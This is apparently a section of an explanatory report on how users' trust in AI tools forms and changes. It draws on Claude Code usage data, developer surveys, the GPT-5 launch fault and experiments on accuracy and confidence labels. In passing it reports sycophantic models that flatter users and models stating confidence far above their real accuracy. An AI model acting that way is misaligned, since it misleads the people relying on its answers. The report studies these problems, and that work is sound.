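Most of the experiments so far took place in a single sitting, but people who use AI for work may judge hundreds of answers over several months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses records from the company's product Claude Code to follow that longer process. Claude Code is a coding *agent*, meaning it can edit files and run commands as well as answer questions.

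At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The rise was gradual, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust builds steadily.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.) Greater trust alone would probably have led them to interrupt it less.

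Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. A new user who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and interrupts when something goes wrong.

This change probably does not explain the whole rise. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve each step and at another when they don't. If the share of turns without approval goes from 20% to 40%, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 9% only if people interrupted 1% of turns with approval and 21% of turns without it. A gap that large is possible, but experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks, and Anthropic found that people interrupt those more often.

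Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than distrust. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone.

Users can also approve each step without checking carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most of the requests were probably for harmless commands, so approving nearly all of them may have been right. But Anthropic suspects that many people were clicking out of habit, and the programmer Simon Willison agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real". Someone who turns the requests off may trust the agent more or just be tired of approving them.

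By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. On 14 August, Anthropic replaced manual approval with an automated safety check as the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans. Any later rise in sessions without manual approval is therefore much weaker evidence of what users chose.

### The users who left

The 20% figure includes everyone who tried Claude Code, while the 40% figure includes only people who kept using it, so the difference could arise even if nobody changed their behavior. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always work without approvals and the other 800 never do. If 60 of the first group and 90 of the second reach 750 sessions, 40% of the remaining users work without approvals.

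People who distrusted the agent after early failures would be especially likely to leave. Users who skip approvals may also complete more sessions because they spend less time on each.

The experienced users were unusual in other ways. The records cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out must have averaged at least about five a day. They must also have joined fairly early, because Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026 and hardly any of those new users could have reached 750 sessions.

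The agent was improving too. When Anthropic's staff used it, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A user was probably working with a better agent in her 750th session than in her tenth, so she had good reason to give it more freedom.

Anthropic argues that better models cannot be the only cause of growing autonomy, because the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each release. Between October and January, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. But this trend covers only the longest turns across all users, so it is weak evidence about why a typical person stops approving each step. She may have done so simply because she discovered the setting that allows it.

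Anthropic could test some of these explanations with records it already has. It could look at the first 50 sessions of users who reached 750. If those users were already skipping approvals in 40% of their early sessions, the apparent change would come from other people leaving. Comparing new and experienced users of the same model in the same week would remove the effect of better models, though the two groups might still differ in other ways. Anthropic could measure the effect of learning the settings by showing the option to skip approvals to a random half of new users on their first day.

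Even these comparisons would measure reliance, not trust. To measure trust, researchers would have to ask users from time to time how likely they think the AI is to succeed at the next task. Comparing their answers with the results would also show whether their trust was becoming better calibrated.

There is little data on people who give up. The closest comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. When a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if it failed and produced no code.

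If people who abandon sessions later abandon the product, few long-term users will be rated as novices. The study does not show whether they do, because its sessions came from about 235,000 people, fewer than two each on average, and most of them could not be followed for long. The ratings also depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly may have made someone look like a novice.

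In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 16.2% of respondents said they did not use AI tools or plan to, according to the news site The Decoder. That group combines people who had tried AI and stopped with people who had never tried it, so the figure doesn't show how many had stopped.

### What users say about checking

In December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 70 languages about their hopes and fears for AI. Unreliability was the most common concern, named by 26.7%, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026). In a broader count that covered the whole of each interview, 37% said unreliable answers get in the way of good decisions, and 79% of them had seen this happen themselves.

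An employee in Brazil reported having to take photographs to convince an AI that it was wrong. An American researcher described a "large, slow hallucination", a series of confident, mutually consistent answers with subtle errors that added up. Comparing each answer with the earlier ones would not have exposed the problem.

Others complained about the work of checking. One American said an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong creates a permanent "fact-check tax". About 18% of those interviewed said AI's time savings could be illusory, either because they had to check its output or because others expected more of them, and nearly all of this group spoke from experience.

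Scientists made the same complaint in earlier interviews that Anthropic (2025) held with 1,250 professionals. Trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79% of the 125 interviews with scientists. One mathematician said checking the output took about as much time as AI had saved. Even so, 91% of the scientists wanted more help from AI in their research. Most used it for tasks such as writing and debugging code, but not for forming hypotheses or running experiments.

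Bad experiences did not always put people off. In the larger study, nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliable answers, yet lawyers were the most likely to say AI had helped them make decisions.

But the interviews left out people who had quit over such failures, because, as Anthropic notes, it interviewed active users who had already found Claude useful. It also invited only people who had signed up at least two weeks earlier, so it missed anyone still forming a first impression. The interviewer, an AI, asked about hopes before fears, and some people may have been more polite about AI because they were talking to one.

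### How trust grows and breaks

Independent studies show more clearly how individuals' trust changes. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) measured students' trust in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, after their first use and again after a longer period.

| Change in trust | After first use | After extended use |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 49.3% | 39.4% |
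| Stayed the same | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| Decreased | 16.9% | 36.6% |

After first use, almost three times as many students gained trust as lost it, but after extended use the two groups were nearly equal in size. The difference between the two periods was significant (*p* = 0.03), while having used Copilot before the study made no significant difference. An average over all the students would have hidden how far their opinions diverged.

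Some professional engineers learned from an early mistake. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) gathered accounts at two points in time. One engineer recalled that the AI had got some code templates completely wrong and admitted, "I was overconfident in the output". At both points, engineers said that using AI well meant staying sceptical and steering it, and they did not describe their trust growing steadily. Experienced Claude Code users may be doing much the same when they let the agent run but interrupt it more.

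Academic researchers' trust in AI seems even less lasting. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 15 participants thought aloud as they worked, and 11 found that they had to keep re-establishing trust by checking. Seven lost confidence when the AI's ideas or summaries were too general, even if the facts were right. Many responded by using AI only for low-stakes tasks.

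Quick feedback can build trust faster. *Vibe coding* (2025) analysed videos of people creating software by telling an AI what they wanted in conversation. One developer accepted the first code with little inspection and trusted the AI more as later outputs worked. Most kept reviewing the AI's output and seemed to avoid trusting it too much. However, people who publish videos of their work are probably more skilled than the average user and may prefer to show sessions that went well.

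People who turn to AI for emotional support often have no correct answer to check its replies against. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied 24 frequent users through diaries, chat transcripts and interviews. The users' trust grew from familiarity, as the AI's replies became more personal, and from feeling in control of the conversation. The AI's consistently warm and persuasive language seemed to encourage this trust and to make people less likely to keep in mind that they were talking to a machine. Trust of this kind can grow for months without the user learning how often the advice is good.

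### More use, less trust

Stack Overflow's yearly surveys show developers using AI more while trusting it less. The table combines figures from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) and *Developer Survey 2026*, and from The Decoder.

| Year | Use AI tools | View them favourably | Trust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | over 70% | – |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% |
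| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% |
| 2026 | – | 62% | question changed |

The size of the fall in trust is uncertain. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that Stack Overflow has also given it as a drop from 40% to 29%, and that a neutral option added in 2025 shifted some of the answers. But a neutral option should draw people from both sides, so it cannot explain why unfavourable views of AI tools rose from 6% to 20% that year.

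In 2026, Stack Overflow announced that 87% of developers had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier. The comparison is misleading because the survey's answer options had changed. The most popular option, chosen by 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Someone who expects half of an AI's answers to be wrong could honestly choose that. Only 6.6% trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions, and 12.3% did not trust it for most work.

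The favourable share rose slightly in 2026, but the surveys reach different people each year. As Our World in Data points out, anyone can take part, and Stack Overflow finds respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Responses fell from about 49,000 to 31,000 in a year. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions. If AI has replaced those visits, the most satisfied AI users may be the least likely to see the survey.

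Still, there is nothing contradictory about using a tool more and trusting it less. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and checking an AI's answer takes ten minutes and catches every error. If the answer is wrong, the user does the task herself. When she thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, she expects to spend 10 + 0.30 × 60 = 28 minutes. If her trust falls to 40%, she expects to spend 46 minutes, which is still less than an hour. Ignoring the time it takes to ask, the AI saves time whenever

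chance that the answer is right > time to check it / time to do the task by hand

Here the threshold is 10/60, or about 17%. If checking took 45 minutes, the threshold would be 75%, and she would lose time even with an AI she trusted at 70%. The mathematician who spends as long checking as AI has saved would gain nothing, even from a perfect system, until they trusted it enough to check less.

New users can also lower average trust. Suppose 60 of 100 developers use AI and 30 of them trust it. Then 20 sceptics start using it because their colleagues do, and only two of them trust it. The share of developers using AI rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of users who trust it falls from 50% to 40%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Users who quit tend to be the most disappointed, so average trust rises when they leave.

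Heavier use also brings more failures, even if the tool improves. If a developer gives an AI ten tasks a week and it fails 10% of them, she sees about one failure a week. If the failure rate halves but she gives it 60 tasks a week, she sees about three. Someone who remembers the number of failures better than the number of successes could conclude that the AI has got worse.

What people mean by trust can change as well. In the three-wave survey reported in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants came to see AI as more dependable for solving problems but became less confident that their data was safe with it. Either change could affect their answers to a general question about whether they view AI favourably.

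Many developers seem to limit AI to work they can check. In the 2026 survey, 67% of those who developed with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well. Only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake could affect customers before anyone noticed.

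## First impressions and the launch of GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. For part of that day, a fault made its answers worse than intended. Many people tried it that day, so they first spot-checked a system that OpenAI had changed by the next morning.

### What happened at the launch

Several models shared the name GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a *router* that chose between them, so users no longer had to pick a model. The router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and what the user had explicitly asked for.

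Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the fault on 8 August in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that, as a result, "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". He didn't say in it how many requests were affected or how much worse the answers were. News reports such as Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) and VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* take the same explanation from Altman. Presumably some hard questions went to the fast model.

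Repairing the router could not fix users' other complaints. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, and many people missed the older model's manner. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes users who felt that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and no longer followed the private language they had built. One commenter in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) found its performance "uneven", sometimes better than the previous version and sometimes behind competitors. Axios also blames the high expectations set by OpenAI's promises, and notes that GPT-5's main strength was coding, which produces few examples that spread online.

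OpenAI responded by adjusting how the router chose models and letting Plus subscribers go back to GPT-4o. It also doubled their usage limits and promised to show more clearly which model was answering. Within days, users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, according to AINews' *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 rollout issues, brings back GPT-4o for users*. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that OpenAI later acknowledged some users had needed more time to move their work to the new model.

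### Complaints, use and trust

Reddit posts provide the closest thing to a measure of lasting damage. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts about AI systems and compared opinions in equal periods before and after each model's release. After GPT-5's release, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the negative share rose by 10.3, the worst result for any OpenAI model in the study.

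Opinion of OpenAI had been getting worse for years, but only by about 0.12 points a week. At that rate, a 10-point rise in negative posts would take more than a year and a half, so the trend explains little of the jump. Complaints about lost features and unreliability fell sharply after the release of GPT-5.1. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a partial recovery, in which people became less angry but not enthusiastic.

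Researchers can't use the posts to separate the effect of the one-day fault from that of losing GPT-4o, because complaints about removed features and forced upgrades rose along with complaints about worse performance. Reddit users are also more technical than most people, and the study used a language model to classify the posts.

Angry posts do not show that people stopped using the product. DeepSeek's R1 had the largest rise in negative posts, at 16 points, partly because so many people wanted to use it that the service kept failing. Posts about R1 alone rose from 119 to 2,253. For GPT-5, Altman reported that requests through OpenAI's service for developers had about doubled within 24 hours, but that increase does not show how long the interest lasted.

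No published data seem to show whether the launch had a lasting effect on individual users' trust or reliance. Growth in the total number of users would not answer this question, because new users could outnumber the disappointed ones who left.

OpenAI could investigate this by using its own records to compare people who sent GPT-5 their first hard question during the fault with people who did so just before or after it. If a smaller share of the first group were still asking it hard questions a month later, the fault would be the likely reason.

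### When the errors come first

Experiments can vary the order of a system's successes and failures while keeping everything else the same. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) reports one in which 111 people reviewed 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name supposedly supplied by an AI. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right names first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

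The order affected trust only among people who had studied entomology. Those who saw the errors first trusted the system much less on average, and their trust stayed fairly low through the 19 right answers that followed. Only 8 of these 27 people said their trust had risen slightly. One noticed the improvement but found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive. Novices trusted the system whichever order they saw, probably because they could not spot its errors.

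Average trust makes the experts look more irrational than they were. A participant who always set her trust equal to the share of right answers so far would average 80% across the eight ratings if the right answers came first and 17% if the wrong ones did. She would finish at 47.5% in both cases.

The final judgments are a fairer test, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 answers. Experts who had seen the right answers first still estimated the system's accuracy significantly higher. But on a final trust questionnaire, the effect of order across all participants just missed significance (*p* = 0.055). The experiment also ended as soon as the number of successes nearly matched the number of failures, so it cannot show whether a longer run of successes would have restored trust.

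*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) tested 201 people in three sessions over a week. In each session, they searched twice for homes that met a list of requirements and could ask an assistant for a suggestion. The assistant's suggestions were either all right or all wrong within a session, and eight groups covered every possible sequence.

Trust recovered when a bad first session was followed by two good ones, rising after each good session. Groups with two good sessions had similar average trust whichever session was bad. When only one session was good, people who had it first reported more trust on average than people who had it last (*p* = 0.013). But this comparison has the same weakness as the average in the insect study, because people whose good session came last had no reason to trust the assistant until then.

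By the final search, 72% of people who looked at the suggestion after one bad and two good sessions accepted it, compared with 89% after three good sessions. About 13 and 16 people accepted it, respectively, which is too few to establish a difference.

Participants earned an extra £1 for each return visit. Someone disappointed by ChatGPT has no such reason to come back, and can't see that it has improved without using it again. Early failures could therefore have lasting effects in ordinary use, even if people readily forgive a system they keep using.

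### Confident mistakes

Trust recovered much less in a betting game described in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023). For each of 60 questions, participants saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then found out. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

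Starting at the eleventh question, the AI gave some participants a run of confident wrong answers. People who saw five of these mistakes bet about 5 cents on average afterwards, compared with 7 cents for those who saw none. The table shows the results for different numbers of confident mistakes.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings per question after the mistakes |
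|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 2.9 cents |

After five mistakes, bets had not recovered by the end. A single mistake had no significant effect. The groups had only 27 to 39 people each, so the small differences between five, seven and nine mistakes may be due to chance.

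The loss of trust also spread between subjects. When the confident mistakes were all in maths or all in trivia, people lowered their bets on the other subject too, by about half as much. This fits the carry-over between tasks that Biswas and colleagues found.

Some of this lasting caution was reasonable. When the simulated AI was working normally, about a quarter of its answers had at least 70% confidence, and those answers were always right. By the end of the game, someone who had seen the five confident mistakes would have seen roughly 14 right answers at that level, so about 74% of the confident answers were right. The comparison group would have seen only right answers at that level. As far as participants knew, the mistakes could start again at any moment.

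GPT-5's users were in a different position, because OpenAI announced that it had fixed the problem. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with 354 people in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*. An image-recognition system drew boxes around blurred faces, and participants moved any box that seemed wrong. The system was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the first 40 images, depending on the group. Participants then read that it was being updated with users' feedback. It was right on 60% of the next 40 images for every group.

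The first session had no detectable effect on trust. In the second, the three groups agreed with the system 63%, 62% and 61% of the time and gave it nearly identical ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they know a model has changed. But every group read the notice, so the experiment can't show that the notice caused the reset, since seeing forty new images might have been enough.

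These four experiments all used simulated systems, and no one seems to have closely replicated them with a language model yet. Jones and colleagues used real language models, but they varied how often the assistant was right, not whether its failures came early or late. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed people about their experiences with language models' false statements; 49% said these experiences had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Some of the significant losses probably occurred during the survey itself, when participants saw an example.

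*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people changed their estimates 10.7% of the time on the task after an AI recommendation they apparently considered an obvious mistake, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But people who rarely change their estimates were more likely to be counted as having seen an obvious mistake. Adjusting for differences between participants and tasks reduced the gap to 0.7 percentage points, and it was no longer significant.

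### Why an old check expires

Suppose a user asked GPT-5 ten hard questions during the fault and got four right answers. Starting from a uniform prior, she would expect a success rate of 5/12, or 42%. If she later asks the repaired system ten questions and gets ten right answers, her estimate rises only to 15/22, or 68%, when she counts all twenty. If she discards the first ten because they came from a faulty system, her estimate is 11/12, or 92%.

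A check may also no longer apply because the company has replaced the model. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that OpenAI is retiring that model as it introduces GPT-6.2, and that some users again consider the replacement worse. A model can also change under the same name. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, many users found that it flattered them too much to be usable. Developers can often keep using a dated copy of a model, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* reports that OpenAI had not provided one for the later version of GPT-4o. Without a copy, nobody can repeat an old check on the same model.

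A router can make a check irrelevant within minutes. A user might get good answers to ten simple questions from the fast model, then ask a hard question that goes to the reasoning model, which she hasn't tested. When GPT-5 launched, smaller models also took over once a user reached her usage limit, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI launches GPT-5 with unified reasoning system*. The quality could therefore drop halfway through a project.

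Two people using the same product may not be using the same model. ChatGPT's free and paid plans got different GPT-6 models, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026). A colleague with a paid account may honestly recommend ChatGPT for a task that the free version does badly.

Old checks can still be useful, because a new model often shares much of its predecessor's training. A user could count each old answer as half an answer. Ten good answers from the old model would then give an expected success rate of 6/7, or 86%, instead of the 92% they would give at full weight. Half is an arbitrary weight, and she should use a lower one if the new model behaves very differently.

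### Measures with some experimental support

Companies could tell users when a model has changed in a way that matters. The study by Pesenti and colleagues is the closest test of this, and its results are encouraging, but it had no comparison group that received no notice. OpenAI already publishes *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, where the entry for 25 August 2026 explains new features and which plans include them. But users who formed their impression on an earlier version need to know which tasks the system now does better or worse.

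To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, a company would need to test each version on more than 400 tasks. That is practical for a company but not for most users. If the company sent notices about changes too often, users would soon stop reading them, so it would have to decide which changes matter. A notice could also lead people to drop their distrust of a system that still deserves it.

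Another option is to give new users practice items with correct answers. Jones and colleagues found that ground-truth feedback made people's reliance depend much more on the assistant's record, but they did not test practice items in a product. Nourani and colleagues propose showing new users both right and wrong answers, so that an unlucky start does not mislead them, but say this needs more research.

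Practice takes time, and the company would have an incentive to choose items that make its system look good. Even a random selection could mislead users, because ten items will often include no failures. The company could add failures deliberately, but it would have to explain that failures are rarer in real use. Items with clear answers also can't prepare users to judge tasks such as writing or planning.

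### Proposals that still need testing

None of these experiments compared a staged release with a sudden one. A staged release exposes fewer people to early faults. GPT-5 was available to more than 700 million users, according to Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025). If OpenAI had started with 1% of them, a fault on the first day would have reached at most about 7 million people. But a small release may not reveal faults that appear only under heavy traffic, and it makes everyone else wait for improvements.

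Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend keeping established models available during a transition where possible. This would let people compare the old and new models on their own work before switching. But the company would have to pay to run both, and some users would put off a change that would help them.

Showing which model produced each answer would help users judge each model separately. Suppose a user has seen six failures in twenty answers, ten from the fast model and ten from the reasoning model. If all six failures came from the fast model, she has good reason to use the reasoning model for similar questions. But many users would not know what the names mean, and a name can bias them. Morabito and colleagues found that people rated the same model as more intelligent when it was described as better.

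Companies could also prompt users to repeat old checks after a major change, perhaps by offering to rerun saved questions. Ten questions would catch a serious decline but often miss a smaller one. If the failure rate doubled from 5% to 10%, all ten answers would still be right 35% of the time. If it stayed at 5%, at least one answer would be wrong 40% of the time, which could cause needless alarm. Users would also have to grade the answers, and if the prompts came too often, they might dismiss them without thinking, just as many Claude Code users seem to have approved its permission requests.

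## What published accuracy figures add

A user can supplement her own ten checks of an AI system with published success rates, which developers and researchers measure on hundreds or thousands of items. A published rate is the system's *stated accuracy*, and the rate she sees for herself is its *observed accuracy*. Stated accuracy usually rests on far more items than she could check, but other people chose those items.

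### Told one figure, shown another

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, separately varied a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed. In their first experiment, 1,994 people read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could switch to it.

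The researchers told four groups that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and gave a fifth group no figure. All five groups saw identical predictions. The figures were true, because the team had built four models with those success rates and picked 40 dates for which all four made the same prediction. Halfway through, a feedback screen showed participants their own score and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

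Before the feedback, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched to its answer more often than people told 60%, 70% or nothing. After the feedback, the differences between groups shrank by roughly half, and the share of variation in switching explained by stated accuracy fell from 6.1% to 1.4%. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

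Two smaller experiments varied the accuracy people observed. Among 757 people, a stated accuracy of 90% still led to more switching than 60% if the model had just got everything right, but not if it had got only 55% right. In the other, with 1,042 people, observed accuracy was 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half, and everyone saw the same predictions in the second. People followed the model more if it had done well earlier, whether the accuracy stated at the start was 50% or 90%. Stated accuracy also kept some influence, even after people had observed 55% accuracy, perhaps because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

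Twenty answers seem too few to have so much influence. The stated figures came from 500 test cases. If those cases were like the ones in the experiment, adding 16 right answers out of 20 should move an estimate of 90% only to 89.6%, and an estimate of 60% to 60.8%. To halve the gap between two such estimates, a person would have to give the 20 answers as much weight as all 500 test cases, which would put the estimates at 85% and 70%. This comparison is rough, because participants knew only that the test set was "large" and the halving was in their choices, not their beliefs.

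Users can reasonably discount a published test, because it may have covered different cases from theirs. Yin and colleagues make this point, but they also warn that a few early answers can make people distrust an accurate model. A model with 90% accuracy has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer out of 20 answers right.

People may also have been comparing the model's score with their own instead of with its stated accuracy. In the first experiment, every group agreed with the model more often after the feedback, including the people who had been told 95% and then saw 80%. If those people had been comparing the two figures, their trust should have fallen. But only 3.4% of participants had matched the model's score, so most had just learned that it was better at the task than they were. Yin and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, with an exception when the model did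 far worse than its stated accuracy.

Outside the laboratory, users don't get a feedback screen showing whether the AI was right. A user who misses errors may therefore overestimate the AI's accuracy and trust that estimate over a published figure that was closer to the truth.

### Labels on a chatbot's answers

A user can't tell from average accuracy whether a particular answer is right, so some designers show how confident the system is in each answer. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added confidence scores to the speed-dating task. Higher scores made people more likely to believe a prediction but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. Stated accuracy and observed accuracy both affected whether people followed the predictions.

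Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested labels on 5,151 American chatbot users. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, and the wrong dose was five times too high. Some screenshots carried a confidence label or percentage, some listed sources, and some had neither.

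People rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost exactly as much (3.77 against 3.62), so a label could affect ratings about as much as actual correctness did, although neither had much effect. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the kind of label no longer had a detectable effect on trust. This is to be expected, because a confidence label applies only to one answer, whereas stated accuracy is still relevant to the next.

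Users may also misunderstand confidence figures. In the team's interviews with eight AI users, some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of being right, while others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate or matched its source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

More detailed displays of uncertainty have not clearly helped people decide better. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a chatbot's answers, four right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three saw it for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning and each word, respectively. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the chatbot from 67% to 73%. People who saw uncertainty for each step clicked fewer links and made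 fewer web searches, perhaps because the display felt like a check in itself. All four groups got between 62% and 66% of the questions right, with no significant differences.

The confidence scores may also have been inaccurate. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that on one difficult benchmark, models that got 16% to 29% of questions right stated confidence levels 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. A display that shows users these confidence levels would greatly overstate how often the model is right.

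Warnings in words seem to lower trust generally. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a series of cards explaining particular risks, each with an example from a health conversation. Among 500 people, the cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. Overall, they did not make people more confident about when to use it, although people who already knew more about AI gained confidence and those who disliked analytical thinking lost some. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's decisions improved.

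Another test involved a *sycophantic* AI, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people. Labels that disclosed the flattery or its effects slightly reduced trust in the system but had little effect on how much its advice influenced people. A plain notice that the system was an AI had no detectable effect on either.

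### Why an average can mislead

A user can't learn from a general warning or an overall score which of her tasks the system does badly. Gans uses the comparison of a bridge with alternating spans of two and eight metres. If a user's tasks are spread evenly along the bridge, most fall on the long spans, where the system is less accurate. A test that counts every span once will therefore overstate the system's accuracy for her.

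The full model assumes that tasks lie along a line, with similar ones close together. Each task has a correct answer that is a number, and this number drifts at random from one task to the next. The system knows the right answers at randomly scattered points and makes the best possible guess in between. For a task at distance *a* from the known point on one side and *b* from the one on the other, the expected squared error is

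error = *ab* / (*a* + *b*)

The error is zero at a known point, largest in the middle of a gap, and averages one sixth of the gap's length. When the known points are scattered at random, a random task falls in a gap that is, on average, twice as long as the average gap. Doubling the number of known points halves all these lengths but leaves the ratio at two, so a better model can still have gaps that surprise its users.

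Gans then compares a user who knows only the average error with one who knows where the system is reliable. Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1, each unit of error subtracts 1, and not using the system is worth 0. On the bridge, the average error is 2/6 = 0.33 on short spans and 8/6 = 1.33 on long ones. Since four in five tasks fall on long spans, the overall average is 1.13. A user who relied on the system for every task would lose an average of 0.13 per task, so one who knows only the overall average should not use it.

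If she can tell the two kinds of span apart, she can use the system only on the short ones, gaining 0.67 on one task in five, or 0.13 per task overall. A user who knew the same system's exact error on every task would also use it near the ends of the long spans, and would gain 0.24 per task.

This advantage shrinks if the system is already good enough to use for everything, or if the user's information about where it fails is unreliable. Unreliable information could be one reason the uncertainty displays in the medical experiment did not help.

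The model's pessimistic result about averages depends on tasks being spread evenly. Developers have good reason to train their systems on what people ask most often. If they succeed, most real tasks will be close to a known point, and an average that weights every region equally could make the system look worse than it is for most users. Either way, an average over the developer's mix of tasks can be wrong for an individual user's mix.

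### What developers publish and must declare

Developers describe their systems in documents called *model cards* or *system cards*. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included a test on prompts meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. In that test, 11.6% of the fast model's answers and 4.8% of the reasoning model's answers contained at least one major factual error.

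These figures are closer to everyday use than exam scores are, but a user would still have had trouble applying them. They average over many subjects, so someone who wanted tax advice couldn't tell whether GPT-5 was strong or weak on tax. An AI system graded the answers and could have made mistakes. Because of the router, a user often couldn't tell which of the two figures applied. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, so the figures no longer describe what ChatGPT's users get.

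Many other models have less documentation. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 17.4% of the cards in that analysis had a completed section on bias, risks and limitations.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems to declare the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices.

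The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

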